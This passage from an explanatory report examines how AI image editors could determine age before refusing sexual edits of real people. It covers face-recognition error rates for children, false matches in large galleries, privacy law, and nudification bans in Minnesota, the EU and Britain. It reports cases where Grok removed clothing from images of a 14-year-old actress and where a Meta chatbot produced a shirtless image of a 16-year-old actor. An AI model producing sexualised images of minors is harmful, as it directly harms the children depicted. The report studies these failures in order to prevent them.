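A company can instead compare the uploaded face with a gallery, which is a stored set of faces of known people, such as public figures. The software turns each face into a string of numbers called a template, then scores how similar two templates are (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*). If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the faces as the same person's.

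People could also register their own likeness. OpenAI offers something similar to public figures, who can fill in a form if they don't want its tools to depict them, according to its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*. A register like this shows a person's age only if the company also asks for their date of birth.

Authorised bodies such as NCMEC and Interpol hold images of identified abuse victims. OpenAI checks uploads against digital fingerprints, which can match a known file. Face recognition could in principle identify a known victim in a new picture, as IWF analysts sometimes do from memory.

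| Route | What it can reveal about age | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the request | Date of birth, if the person is well known | Proof that the name fits the photograph |
| Gallery of public figures | Usually a public date of birth | The photograph's date |
| Registered likeness | Date of birth, if the register records it | The photograph's date, and everyone who hasn't registered |
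| Images of known victims | Often an age or date of birth from the investigation | The date of any new source photograph |

### Why a date of birth may not be enough

Anyone who is under 18 today was under 18 in every photograph ever taken of them, so a current minor's correct date of birth is enough to establish that they were a minor in the photograph, whenever it was taken.

That doesn't work for adults. Suppose the woman with the photograph from age 14 has just turned 27. She turned 18 nine years ago, so any photograph taken before then shows a minor, but her date of birth doesn't show when the uploaded photograph was taken.

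Other copies of the photograph can narrow the range. If somebody posted it online 12 years ago, she was at most 15 in it. A recent first posting doesn't show that the photograph is recent, because people often share old ones.

Film stills seem easier to date, but a system could use the release date instead of the filming date, and studios often release a series long after filming it. If the gap were two years, the system would calculate a 17-year-old's age as 19.

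A conflict between a person's date of birth and their apparent age is also useful evidence. If the system recognises the person in an upload as a woman of 27 but a classifier estimates that she looks 14, the picture may be from her childhood, or someone may have de-aged it. The match or the age estimate could also be wrong. The system can't always distinguish between these explanations, but there is good reason to refuse a sexual edit in each case.

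### Famous minors

Recognition is best suited to child actors and other famous minors, because their dates of birth are usually public and the date of the photograph doesn't matter. Even so, two large companies' tools have failed to protect them.

Around New Year 2026, X users had Grok remove clothing from images of a 14-year-old actress in a popular television series, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's Grok under fire for generating explicit AI images of minors* (2026). IBTimes UK reports that the source photographs were taken during filming, when she was about 12, and that the edited images showed her in revealing clothing. She was therefore about two years older than in the photographs, but a minor at both ages.

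An appearance check might well have been enough here, because the classifier in the worked example would mistake only about 6% of 12-year-olds for adults. Recognising the person therefore helps most with older teenagers.

Meta let users create public chatbots of child celebrities, and in Reuters tests, one named after a 16-year-old actor produced a lifelike shirtless image of him (Taipei Times, 2025). Because the chatbot bore his name, Meta could have learned his age from a simple lookup, without face recognition.

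Samaa TV reports that Meta spokesman Andy Stone admitted the company's tools had produced intimate images and content featuring child celebrities, in violation of its own rules. He said the rules allow pictures of public figures but ban nude or sexually suggestive ones. As he described it, the ban applies at every age, so the failure was in enforcement. Meta removed about a dozen celebrity chatbots.

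OpenAI's earlier DALL·E image models used technical measures intended to prevent any picture of a public figure. That required a way to recognise famous people or their names, but not their ages. The 2025 editor has a narrower rule, aimed at public figures who are minors. This permits more satire and political comment, but OpenAI now has to know which public figures are under 18.

A list of minors also needs a rule for young actors who turn 18. Removing them would leave their childhood photographs unprotected, so it would be better to keep former child stars on the list and treat undated photographs of them as ones that may show a minor.

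On its policy page, OpenAI also tells users not to edit images of real people without their explicit consent. This rule covers private people of every age, but OpenAI relies on users to follow it because the company can't tell from a photograph whether the person consented. OpenAI's September 2026 system card describes checks on requests, uploads and results, none of which identifies the person shown.

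### Face recognition of children

Face recognition works less well on children than on adults, partly because the software rates different children as more similar to each other. *Child Face Recognition at Scale*, a 2023 benchmark, measured this with computer-generated faces. The threshold was set so that the software wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of different people. Among adults aged 20 or over, it then failed to match two pictures of the same person 1.5% of the time for women and 0.4% for men. The rates were 4.1% for girls and 2.0% for boys aged 13 to 16, and about 7% for both sexes aged one to four. Computer-generated children may be more or less alike than real ones, so the trend is more reliable than the exact rates.

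Face recognition is least reliable for the youngest children. Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers*, photographed 30 children under three in seven sessions over about two years. At a threshold that wrongly accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different children, the software recognised only 30.7% of matching pairs for babies under six months, and 64.7% for children aged two and a half to three. The sample is small, but *Identity Document to Selfie Face Matching Across Adolescence* (2019), which used 4.56 million passport-style images, also found that infants, toddlers and young children were harder to match, whether or not much time had passed between pictures.

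Researchers disagree about whether girls are harder to recognise. The 2019 paper cites a test in which every matcher was less accurate for females. But *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017), which followed 919 children aged two to 18 for an average of 4.2 years, found that girls had higher match scores when the software compared two pictures of the same child. Both could be true, because the software might give high scores to two pictures of the same girl and still confuse different girls more often than different boys.

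Children become harder to recognise over time as they grow. In *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data*, Hossain and Schuckers (2026) used photographs of schoolchildren, mostly aged four to 14, taken every six months for about three years. They kept a fifth of the children for testing, which is about 66 if they used the whole dataset of 330. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the software is set to wrongly match different people as often as it fails to match the same person.

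| Version of the software | Equal error rate after 6 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 1.18% | 2.49% |
| Further trained on real children's photographs | 0.73% | 1.83% |
| Further trained on real and computer-generated photographs | 0.07% | 0.98% |

The extra training helped a lot, although even the best version did worse as the gap grew. These rates also come from good conditions, with front-facing classroom photographs and steady lighting, and they are much too high for searching a large gallery. In a gallery of 100,000 people, a system that wrongly accepted 0.98% of comparisons would produce about 980 false matches for every upload. It would need a far stricter threshold, and would then miss more of the children it should find.

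### Matching a child to the adult

Results for adults are much better, even across long gaps between photographs. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on the state of the technology, Grother (2026) described putting a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searching it with later photographs. Ten algorithms still ranked him first with a picture taken 17 years later. The test covered only one man, who was an adult throughout, and Grother still lists long-term ageing and children among the main remaining sources of error.

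The standard tests have similar limits. In 2019, NIST reported that the best algorithms, given good portraits, ranked the right person first about 99.9% of the time in a gallery of 12 million. But in at least 5% of images, the correct match scored so low that a person had to judge whether it was real. NIST's ageing test uses photographs taken up to 18 years after a person's first (NIST, 2021), but these are police mugshots.

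The woman of 27 presents a different problem, because the upload shows her at 14 and a gallery might hold only recent pictures. A system would then have to match faces 13 years apart, across the end of puberty. Researchers have little data for testing such matches. Of the eight datasets that Hossain and Schuckers list, only two span early childhood and adulthood, and they contain 745 and 568 people.

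A gallery could avoid much of the difficulty by including dated pictures of each person at several ages, which are easy to find for a former child actor. The software could then compare the upload with a picture from about the same time. If the upload best matched the actor's pictures from ages 13 to 15, that would also suggest she was about that age in it. For someone like Ashley St. Clair, who became well known as an adult, a company would probably have no childhood pictures.

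Recognition should also use the source photograph, not the edited result. Grother's conditions for a reliable search include an unmanipulated image, and de-aging changes the features that the software compares.

### False matches in a large gallery

Each upload has to be compared with everyone in the gallery, so even a tiny error rate adds up. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a gallery holds 100,000 people and that the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match for an upload of someone outside the gallery is

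1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%.

According to Grother's talk, Apple claims a false match rate of one in a million for Face ID, its phone-unlocking system. Apple warns that false matches are more likely for twins, siblings and children under 13. Grother and colleagues also found more false matches among children, especially the youngest, and that false match rates often differ between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than 100.

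The illustrative result is very sensitive to both the gallery and the error rate:

| Wrong matches per comparison | Gallery of 2,000 | Gallery of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 10 in 1,000,000 | 2% | 63% |
| 30 in 1,000,000 | 6% | 95% |

The last row uses the overall rate at which NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares false matches between groups.

Real comparisons aren't independent. If an upload resembles one person in the gallery, it probably resembles that person's sister too, so false matches cluster on some faces. At an average false match rate of one in a million, clustering can raise the overall chance from 9.5% to at most 10%, and it could make it much lower. But the risk would be higher for people who resemble many others in the gallery. In Grother's figures for one algorithm with an overall rate of 30 in a million, the rate reached about 645 in a million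 for some groups of men born in the same region. NIST also cautions that some search algorithms don't make a separate comparison with every person, so this formula doesn't apply to them.

A company can choose a stricter threshold. According to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), one of NEC's algorithms missed 0.15% of the people it should have found in NIST's 2024 results, while giving a false match in one search in 1,000. An image editor is unlikely to do as well with dim, tilted snapshots of teenagers.

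Even a false match rate of one in 1,000 uploads is high if few uploads show anyone in the gallery. Suppose 1,000 of a million uploads show someone in the gallery, and the system finds nearly all of them. It would also flag about 1,000 strangers, so about half its matches would be wrong. At a false match rate of 9.5%, it would flag about 95,000 strangers, and only about one match in 96 would be right.

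The harm from a false match depends on how the system uses it. Confusing twins still gives the right date of birth. But if the system takes a private girl of 15 for an adult singer and trusts the singer's date of birth, it could clear a sexual edit of a child. A system that uses recognition only to add reasons for refusal can't make that mistake. It might wrongly take an adult for a famous minor, but refusing a sexual edit of her does no harm. Reporting a user to NCMEC because of a face match is far more serious than refusing an edit, so a person should check the match first.

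### The privacy objection

To find a few famous minors, a company would have to scan the faces of everyone in an upload, including bystanders and children who have never used its service. Privacy law treats scanning faces differently from storing a photograph.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, one of the strictest such laws in the United States, requires a company to get a person's written release before collecting a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a suit under the Act over software that suggested whom to tag in photographs. An image editor could ask its user for a release, but it has no way to ask a classmate who appears in the user's picture.

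The law may allow a limited gallery in some circumstances. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by a man who didn't use Facebook but appeared in other people's uploads. Facebook had turned his face into numbers to compare with its users' templates, but the court held that the Act didn't cover those numbers because they couldn't identify him. A company that discarded the template of everyone who wasn't in its gallery could make the same argument. It would still need a lawful basis for the faces in the gallery, and the ruling doesn't bind Illinois state courts.

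The EU's GDPR gives special protection to biometric data processed to identify a person uniquely. Companies need a specific exception to process it, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. A photograph counts as biometric data only when software processes it to identify someone uniquely. Since February 2025 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV. That ban might not cover a hand-made list of famous minors, but the GDPR would still apply.

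Providers also have good reasons not to identify strangers. When OpenAI gave GPT-4 the ability to read images in 2023, it trained the model to refuse to identify people from their faces. A tool that names anyone in a snapshot would help stalkers, including people who want to find a child. A safety check could recognise people without disclosing their names, but its refusals might still reveal information about them. If a tool permitted sexual edits of adults and refused them only for recognised minors, a refusal would suggest that the person was in the tool's gallery of known minors. If the gallery contained abuse victims, a refusal could expose someone as a victim. Refusing sexual edits of everybody avoids this problem, but recognition then adds little to the decision to refuse.

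The most serious objection is that recognition would protect few of the people who need it. The girls in Almendralejo, Westfield and Lancaster were private individuals, as were Jane Doe 4 and the five women in the Tatum photograph, and none would have appeared in a gallery of public figures. A company could include them only by collecting the faces of ordinary children on a huge scale, and if that database leaked, it would endanger far more children than it had protected.

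### Ways to limit the intrusion

One reply is to do the matching on the user's own phone, so that the face template never reaches the company, which reduces the risk of a central leak. But many image editors run on company servers and receive the photograph anyway, and the gallery would have to be on the phone, where someone might extract it. That risk might be acceptable for public figures, but it would be indefensible for abuse victims, whose faces should stay with the authorised bodies that already hold them.

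Another is an opt-in register, in which adults could enrol themselves and parents could enrol their children. This solves the problem of consent for the people enrolled, but not for everyone else whose face the system scans. Parents would also have to update the pictures regularly, since the error rate in Hossain and Schuckers' study roughly doubled between six months and three years with the software as supplied. Few families would register a daughter before anything had happened to her, so most victims would still be missing from the register.

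A register of photographs would be less intrusive than a register of faces. The woman of 27 could submit a digital fingerprint of her portrait from age 14 and the year it was taken. An image editor that received the same portrait could then determine her age in it without scanning her face, and refuse to sexualise it. Take It Down already uses fingerprints of sexual images, and the same method could work for innocent ones. The register wouldn't help with photographs she had forgotten or never seen, and a company would need to stop people from registering pictures that aren't theirs.

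Limiting recognition to public figures is the most practical of these options, at least where the law permits it. With 2,000 famous minors and former child stars in the gallery, the illustrative false match rate falls to 0.2% per upload. Their dates of birth are public, and the company wouldn't need to store the faces of private children. But a company should first check requests for names, which requires no biometric data and would have been enough to identify the actor in the Meta case.

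## Laws that forbid intimate edits of anyone, whatever their age

Legislators in Minnesota and the EU have banned tools that make intimate images of real people of any age. Under these bans, a tool can refuse to undress the girl in a photograph taken at 14 or in one taken at 27, without anyone having to estimate her age or identify her. Using face recognition to identify people might protect a few famous minors, but it would intrude on everyone else's privacy.

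Age still matters after a tool has made a forbidden edit. It may determine the offence and the penalty, as it does under the Take It Down Act, and whether a US company must report the image as suspected CSAM. But a reviewer or investigator usually has more time to judge age than software has when it processes an upload. A mistake at that stage might lead to the wrong charge or a missed report, but it wouldn't cause the tool to make the image.

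### Minnesota's definitions and penalties

Minnesota's ban took effect on 1 August 2026 and was the first of its kind in the United States, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. State senator Erin Maye Quade, who wrote the ban, began work on it two years earlier. CBS News' *Request by Elon Musk's xAI to temporarily halt Minnesota nudification technology ban* reports that a group of women had told her that a man they knew had turned their social media photographs into realistic sexual images.

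Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, to "nudify" an image of an identifiable person means to alter or generate it so that it shows an intimate part the original didn't show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the part belongs to the person depicted. That person is identifiable if they or anyone else can recognise them from the image, or if personal information displayed with it identifies them. The definition doesn't mention age, so it would cover pictures like those in Almendralejo without a court having to decide how old the bodies looked.

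The Act takes its definition of "intimate part" from the state's law on sexual offences. The Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) list the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. This list is awkward to apply to pictures. Swapping jeans for a swimsuit can reveal an inner thigh, and removing a man's shirt arguably reveals a breast, because the definition isn't limited to women. The ban could therefore cover many of Grok's swimwear edits, which the Take It Down Act generally doesn't cover.

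Under the Act, anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service must not let users nudify images with it or nudify images for them. Nobody may advertise such a service. A boy who uploads a classmate's photograph to one isn't liable under this law, though he may be under others. Tools that require substantial technological or artistic skill from the user are exempt, which protects ordinary photo editors in which someone paints by hand, but probably not an automatic function in the same software.

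A person depicted in a nudified image can sue for up to three times her actual losses, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a hundred edits could cost a company as much as $50 million. (FOX 9's *Minnesota's AI nudification ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI* (2026) wrongly describes the $500,000 as a minimum.)

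The law has no exception for consent, although press reports often call it a ban on nonconsensual images. If a woman uploads a recent photograph of herself and asks for a nude version, the tool's owner breaks the law by supplying it. Good safeguards are not a defence either. In OpenAI's tests of its Sunburst model, about 0.5% of adversarial sexual requests produced an unsafe image. A company could face the penalty for any such image that was a realistic nude of a real person.

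### xAI's challenge

At the end of July 2026, xAI sued to have the law struck down under the First Amendment. On 31 July, District Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI's request to suspend the law immediately, because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it to sue. On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for the rest of the case. CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports that he criticised the delay again and found no threat of irreparable harm. *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* (Kim, 2026) quotes his finding that the balance of equities favoured the state "heavily".

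The Eighth Circuit disagreed and put the law on hold on 2 October while xAI appeals, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. Courts normally consider an appeal's chance of success before granting such an order, so the judges may think xAI has a good case. But an order without reasons is weak evidence of that, and no court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

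#### Is the ban too broad?

xAI's complaint calls the law "vastly overinclusive" because it bans "non-sexual, consensual, and non-disseminated speech". It isn't hard to find examples. An online shop might let a customer see herself in a swimsuit before she buys it. The picture could reveal her inner thighs, so the shop might be breaking the law even though she asked for the picture and nothing about it is sexual. Two adults who make intimate edits of themselves and show nobody else would have no lawful automatic tool for it.

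The law doesn't cover all satire. A cartoonish nude of a politician falls outside the definition because it wouldn't convince a reasonable person that the body was really his. A convincing fake is covered even if its political point is obvious. The law could also have covered the picture Musk shared on 31 December of himself in a bikini, if it looked real and the original showed him fully dressed.

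Minnesota told the appeals court that it had passed the law to combat a "staggering amount" of CSAM from AI products, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*. That purpose doesn't by itself explain why the law also bans edits of adults. It supports the wider ban because a tool can't reliably tell older teenagers from adults, so a nudify tool limited to adults would still produce nude images of many minors.

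xAI could reply that a higher age threshold would prevent most of those mistakes. But many of the adults would still be people who had never agreed to the edit, and no classifier can estimate consent. Lawmakers have said they tailored the law to nonconsensual images, according to FOX 9. That is a good reason to cover adults, but it is hard to reconcile with the lack of an exception for those who do agree.

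The Eighth Circuit's precedent could help either side. In *Anderson*, the court upheld the conviction because the altered picture harmed the girl directly and no less restrictive law would have protected her. Minnesota can argue that a realistic fake nude harms a woman of 30 in much the same way. xAI can answer that legislators could have written a less restrictive law by exempting consenting adults and leaving out inner thighs.

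xAI seems to be right about the swimsuit shop and the consenting adults. It has a weaker case that the law was causing it urgent harm. By its own account, it already "strictly prohibits" nude or sexualised images of people without their consent, and it has sued users who got round its blocks.

### The EU ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reproduces the wording:

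- The intimate-image ban, Article 5(1)(ba), covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". It applies unless the person has given "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation".
- The CSAM ban, Article 5(1)(bb), covers AI systems that generate or manipulate material defined as child pornography, or as a pornographic performance, in the 2011 directive. It doesn't apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, which is meant for people with a legitimate reason to handle such material.

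Only the intimate-image ban depends on consent, and that consent must cover the specific edit. Cnews.cz's *EU tvrdě zaklekla na svlékací aplikace* (2026), a Czech report citing the EU and the Czech telecoms regulator, explains that general permission to use a photograph isn't enough. For example, a model who signed a standard release for a clothing catalogue hasn't agreed to nude edits of the photos.

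Unlike Minnesota, the EU also takes safeguards into account. A company may not market a system intended to produce banned material. If the system has another purpose, the company still breaks the law when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to reliably prevent it and correct reported misuse. An ordinary image editor that fails once in several hundred hostile attempts could remain lawful, depending on how regulators interpret "reliably". A tool built to undress people would be unlawful unless it had a sound way to obtain consent and exclude minors.

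Deployers, who are the users of a system, break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a schoolboy using a nudify tool would normally be covered by criminal or privacy law instead.

#### Enforcement

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the bans, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta about nudify apps on their services.

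When the EU ban took effect, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed a regulator for the AI Act, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which retells a Politico report. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudify websites that day. This finding is a useful baseline, but one day is too short to judge the ban.

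Jarovsky points out that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A nudify business with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000, less than a fifth of Minnesota's maximum for a single edit. Removal from app stores and search results may hurt such businesses more than the fine.

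Some critics think the ban requires victims to prove too much. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, objects that it protects only people who can show they are identifiable, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). The researcher Silvia Semenzin thinks whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent. She has a point, since a company can record consent much more easily than a woman can prove she never gave it.

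It is also unclear whether a bikini edit shows "intimate parts". Fake bikini pictures of a politician were among the Grok images that prompted the ban, so its supporters presumably hoped it would cover them. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

### The British offences

Britain has created offences of making or supplying "purported intimate image generators", its legal term for nudify tools, in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) announced guidance for the police on 15 October 2026. It gives no start date for the offences, so they may not be in force yet. Their name refers to intimate images in general, not to children, which suggests that they protect adults too, as the Minnesota and EU bans do.

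Britain still uses some tests based on appearance. A separate offence of possessing or publishing certain realistic pornography took effect in England and Wales on 6 November 2026. It covers sexual activity between at least two people if a reasonable person would think that one of them is under 16 or pretending to be. The Legal 500's *New Pornography Laws* (2026) gives maximum sentences of three years for possession and five for publication. An adult who could not plausibly be under 16 doesn't count as pretending.

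The new offence covers AI-made and altered images that seem to show real people, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026). A de-aged picture of this kind would usually have been illegal already under the rule on pseudo-photographs, which uses a threshold of 18. But the new offence has a defence for people who keep images of themselves. A woman of 30 who de-aged a private picture of herself and a partner might have a defence to the new charge but not to the older one.

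### What still depends on age

#### Consenting adults

An exception for consent makes age relevant again. A company in the EU that lets adults make intimate edits of themselves must confirm that the person in the upload consents and that the picture doesn't show a child, because the CSAM ban has no consent exception. If the 27-year-old woman uploads the photograph of herself at 14, her passport shows that she is an adult today and a signed form shows that she consents, but neither shows how old she was in the photograph.

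The company could largely solve this by accepting only a photo taken during the identity check, which would also make it harder to upload someone else's photo. Minnesota avoids the problem by not allowing the exception, but this makes its law overbroad, as xAI complains.

#### De-aged results

A law that ignores age can fail to cover a de-aged picture. If someone edits a nude photograph of an adult to make her look like a child, the result reveals no intimate part that the original didn't show, so it isn't "nudified" under Minnesota's definition. The EU's intimate-image ban has a similar gap, because under Article 5(1b) an edit doesn't count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of a sexual activity.

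In the EU, the CSAM ban should fill this gap, because the directive's definition includes people who appear to be children. The ban may also cover de-aged pictures in countries whose criminal law exempts them, because the option to exempt adults is in Article 5 of the directive and the AI Act refers only to the definitions in Article 2. On that reading, a regulator could fine a company for a tool that de-ages a singer in a sexual image, even though the person who made the picture had committed no child abuse offence. The company might argue that the national exemption counts as a "without right" defence.

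Minnesota's Act has no second ban of this kind. Even if the editor starts from a clothed photograph, a viewer who recognises the singer might not believe that a child's body is hers, in which case the edit would not meet the realism condition.

#### Sexual edits without an intimate part

An edit can also sexualise a child who stays fully dressed, for instance by changing her pose. The Minnesota Act doesn't cover this if no intimate part is visible. The EU's bans probably don't either, unless the result shows sexually explicit conduct. British law might cover it, because its standard for pseudo-photographs of children is indecency.

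Legislators could extend the age-blind rule to every suggestive pose, but that would stop a dancer from editing a publicity photograph or a lingerie brand from changing an advertisement. These edits are acceptable only when the person is a consenting adult, so a tool that permits them has to consider age.

An automated image editor can at least err on the side of refusal by setting its age threshold well above 18. Few of the young adults it refused would lose much, and a professional could still make the edit by hand.

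## The age tests compared across the cases

A tool that refuses intimate edits of everyone rarely needs to know anybody's age. A tool for consenting adults does, and so does anyone who has to decide whether a finished image is CSAM. They could apply any of three tests to a sexual edit of a real person:

- The current-age test: refuse if the person is under 18 today.
- The source-age test: refuse if the person was under 18 in the source photograph.
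- The apparent-age test: refuse if the person looks under 18 in the result.

The current-age and source-age tests are identity-anchored, and the apparent-age test is appearance-anchored. The table assumes the checker has every age right. "Pass" means only that the test gives no reason to refuse, and the edit may still lack the person's consent.

| The edit | Current-age test | Source-age test | Apparent-age test |
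|---|---|---|---|
| A schoolgirl of 15 in a recent photograph, her looks unchanged | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A singer of 30, de-aged to look nine | Pass | Pass | Refuse |
| A woman of 27 in a photograph from age 14, her looks unchanged | Pass | Refuse | Refuse |
| A girl of 15, edited to look like an adult | Refuse | Refuse | Pass |
| A woman of 22 who naturally looks 16, in a recent photograph | Pass | Pass | Refuse |

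A rule to protect children should stop the first four edits. The current-age test misses the singer and the 27-year-old woman. The source-age test misses only the singer, and the apparent-age test misses only the girl edited to look adult. Used together, the source-age and apparent-age tests catch all four, but they also block the edit of the 22-year-old woman, who naturally looks young.

The apparent-age test leaves a gap when used alone, as a new British offence shows. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", with up to five years in prison. For realistic edits, the offence relies on the older law on pseudo-photographs, so the test is the impression an image conveys. A tool adapted to make adults look like children in sexual pictures would be illegal even if nobody ever uploaded a photograph of a child. The offence might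 not cover a tool that always gave minors convincingly adult bodies, although the separate offence for nudify tools could. The image-generator offence was not in force when the Act passed.

### Why the source-age test includes the current-age test

A person who is *a* years old today was *a* − *y* years old in a photograph taken *y* years ago. So anyone who is under 18 today was also under 18 in the source photograph. The reverse isn't always true, since a woman who is 27 today was 14 in a photograph taken 13 years ago.

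The source-age test gives an answer that never changes, and a checker who knows the person's age in the source photograph can ignore their age today. Suppose a boy edits a classmate's picture in May, when she is 17, and she turns 18 in June. A moderator who applies the current-age test in July will allow the image. A court can avoid this by using her age on the day of the edit, but a platform that finds the image later may not know when the edit was made.

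The two age tests in the federal definition of an identifiable minor, both already in Justia's *2001 US Code* (2001), overlap in the same way. When the editor uses a photograph of a girl who is still a minor, the test for use of her "image as a minor" already covers her. The test for her age at the time of the edit matters only if the editor used no photograph of her.

### When age today is still needed

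An image generator can depict a famous person from a name alone. When nobody uploads a photograph, the source-age test cannot be applied. If the person is a 16-year-old actor, as in the Meta chatbot case, his current age is enough to establish that he is a minor. His apparent age might not be, because the generated picture could make him look 20.

Age today is also enough when the person is still a minor and nobody can date the photograph.

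A harder case is an actress of 19 who became famous at 12. An image model may have learned her face almost entirely from pictures of her as a child, even though the user uploads none. She passes the current-age test, and she also passes the apparent-age test if she looks 19 in the picture. It would be safer to treat her name like an undated photograph and keep refusing for some years after her 18th birthday.

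If an editor combines several photographs of one person, the person's age in the earliest one should count, since the likeness may come mainly from it. The combined test is to refuse a sexual edit if the person was under 18 in any source photograph or looks under 18 in the result. If there is no source photograph, the test uses the person's current age instead of their age when photographed.

### Exceptions to the combined test

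#### Two people in one body

"The person" is ambiguous when an edit joins two people. The Almendralejo images had a girl's face and apparently an adult's body, but another edit could put a 30-year-old's face on a real 16-year-old's body. A checker who dated only the photograph of the face would pass that image if the result looked adult. The source-age test therefore has to cover everyone whose photograph was used in the image. The federal identifiable-minor rule may not cover a minor whose body alone was used, because it requires the minor to be recognisable.

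#### Adults presented as children

Someone could edit a picture of a 30-year-old woman so that she still looks 30, then caption it as a picture of a 15-year-old. Neither her actual age nor her apparent age would then be a reason to refuse. Some laws instead depend on how the person is presented. *Five-year sentences* (Rivera, 2026) describes the British ban on pornography in which adults pretend to be children, but that ban wouldn't cover a woman who plainly looks 30.

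Romania's parliament approved a broader wording in September 2026. Realitatea's *Inteligența artificială intră în Codul Penal* quotes a definition that includes sexually explicit material, AI-generated or not, presenting "an adult as a minor". That wording doesn't require the adult to look young. The bill then went to the president for promulgation, according to Știrile ProTV's *Parlamentul înăsprește pedepsele pentru exploatarea sexuală online a copiilor*.

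An image editor should probably check the user's request for such claims, but a separate rule about what users say would be better for this than an extension of the age tests. A viewer can see that the woman is an adult, so the picture is unlikely to make police search for a missing girl. The objection is that the picture encourages sexual interest in children, but the evidence for this is uncertain.

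#### Edits that a criminal court might excuse

The combined test also prohibits some edits where the case for punishment is weak. One is a 30-year-old woman's edit of a sexual picture of herself to look younger, which she keeps private. Another is the edit of the photograph taken when the woman was 14, which is so thorough that she looks 27.

A company can reasonably refuse an edit that a state would be wrong to prosecute, because prosecution may send the user to prison, while a refusal only denies them a picture. *Directive 2011/93/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) lets EU member states exempt people who produce realistic images of a child and keep them solely for their own use. The exemption applies only if they used no pornographic material showing a real or apparent child and there is no risk of dissemination. A company that gives a user a downloadable file can't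 rule out that risk.

### Combining two uncertain answers

A checker usually has estimates of age, not dates of birth. As an illustration, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the source photograph shows a minor and a 0.2 chance that the result looks like one, in the sense that most viewers would say so. The chance that at least one of these is true is

P(source or result) = 0.3 + 0.2 − P(both).

The subtraction is necessary because simply adding 0.3 and 0.2 counts the cases where both are true twice. The chance of both can't be less than zero or more than 0.2, so the answer lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Where it falls depends on how the two are related:

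| Relation between source and result | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| They are never both true | 0 | 0.50 |
| They are independent | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Half the sources that show a minor give a result that looks like one | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Only sources that show a minor give a result that looks like one | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A person's age in the source photograph and their apparent age in the result are rarely independent, because both pictures usually show the same face. If an edit doesn't change how old a 14-year-old girl looks, she will probably look like a minor in the result too. For edits like this, 0.44 is too high and the answer is closer to 0.3.

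By contrast, edits that age a minor or de-age an adult meet only one of the two conditions. When someone ages a minor, only the source photograph shows a minor, and when someone de-ages an adult, only the result looks like one. If a company received only these two kinds of edit, the correct combined estimate would be the sum of its two estimates, 0.5. A company that kept only the higher estimate would get 0.3, so it would underestimate the risk most in the cases where actual and apparent age conflict. If it doesn't know what the edit did, adding the estimates is the cautious choice.

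A classifier's errors on the upload and the result aren't independent either. With its threshold at 18, the classifier in the earlier worked example mistakes 40% of 17-year-olds for adults. If its errors were independent, it would miss only 16% of them on both checks, and it would wrongly flag about 38% of 21-year-olds at least once, up from 21% with a single check. But the same classifier will probably misclassify both images of a girl whose face looks old for her age, so a second check would catch fewer additional minors and wrongly flag fewer additional adults than it would if the errors were independent.

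### Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

A company has to decide how high the combined probability must be before it refuses. Let *M* be the cost of making a sexual image that the test should have stopped, *R* the cost of wrongly refusing an adult, and *p* the probability that at least one condition is true. Refusing is better on average when

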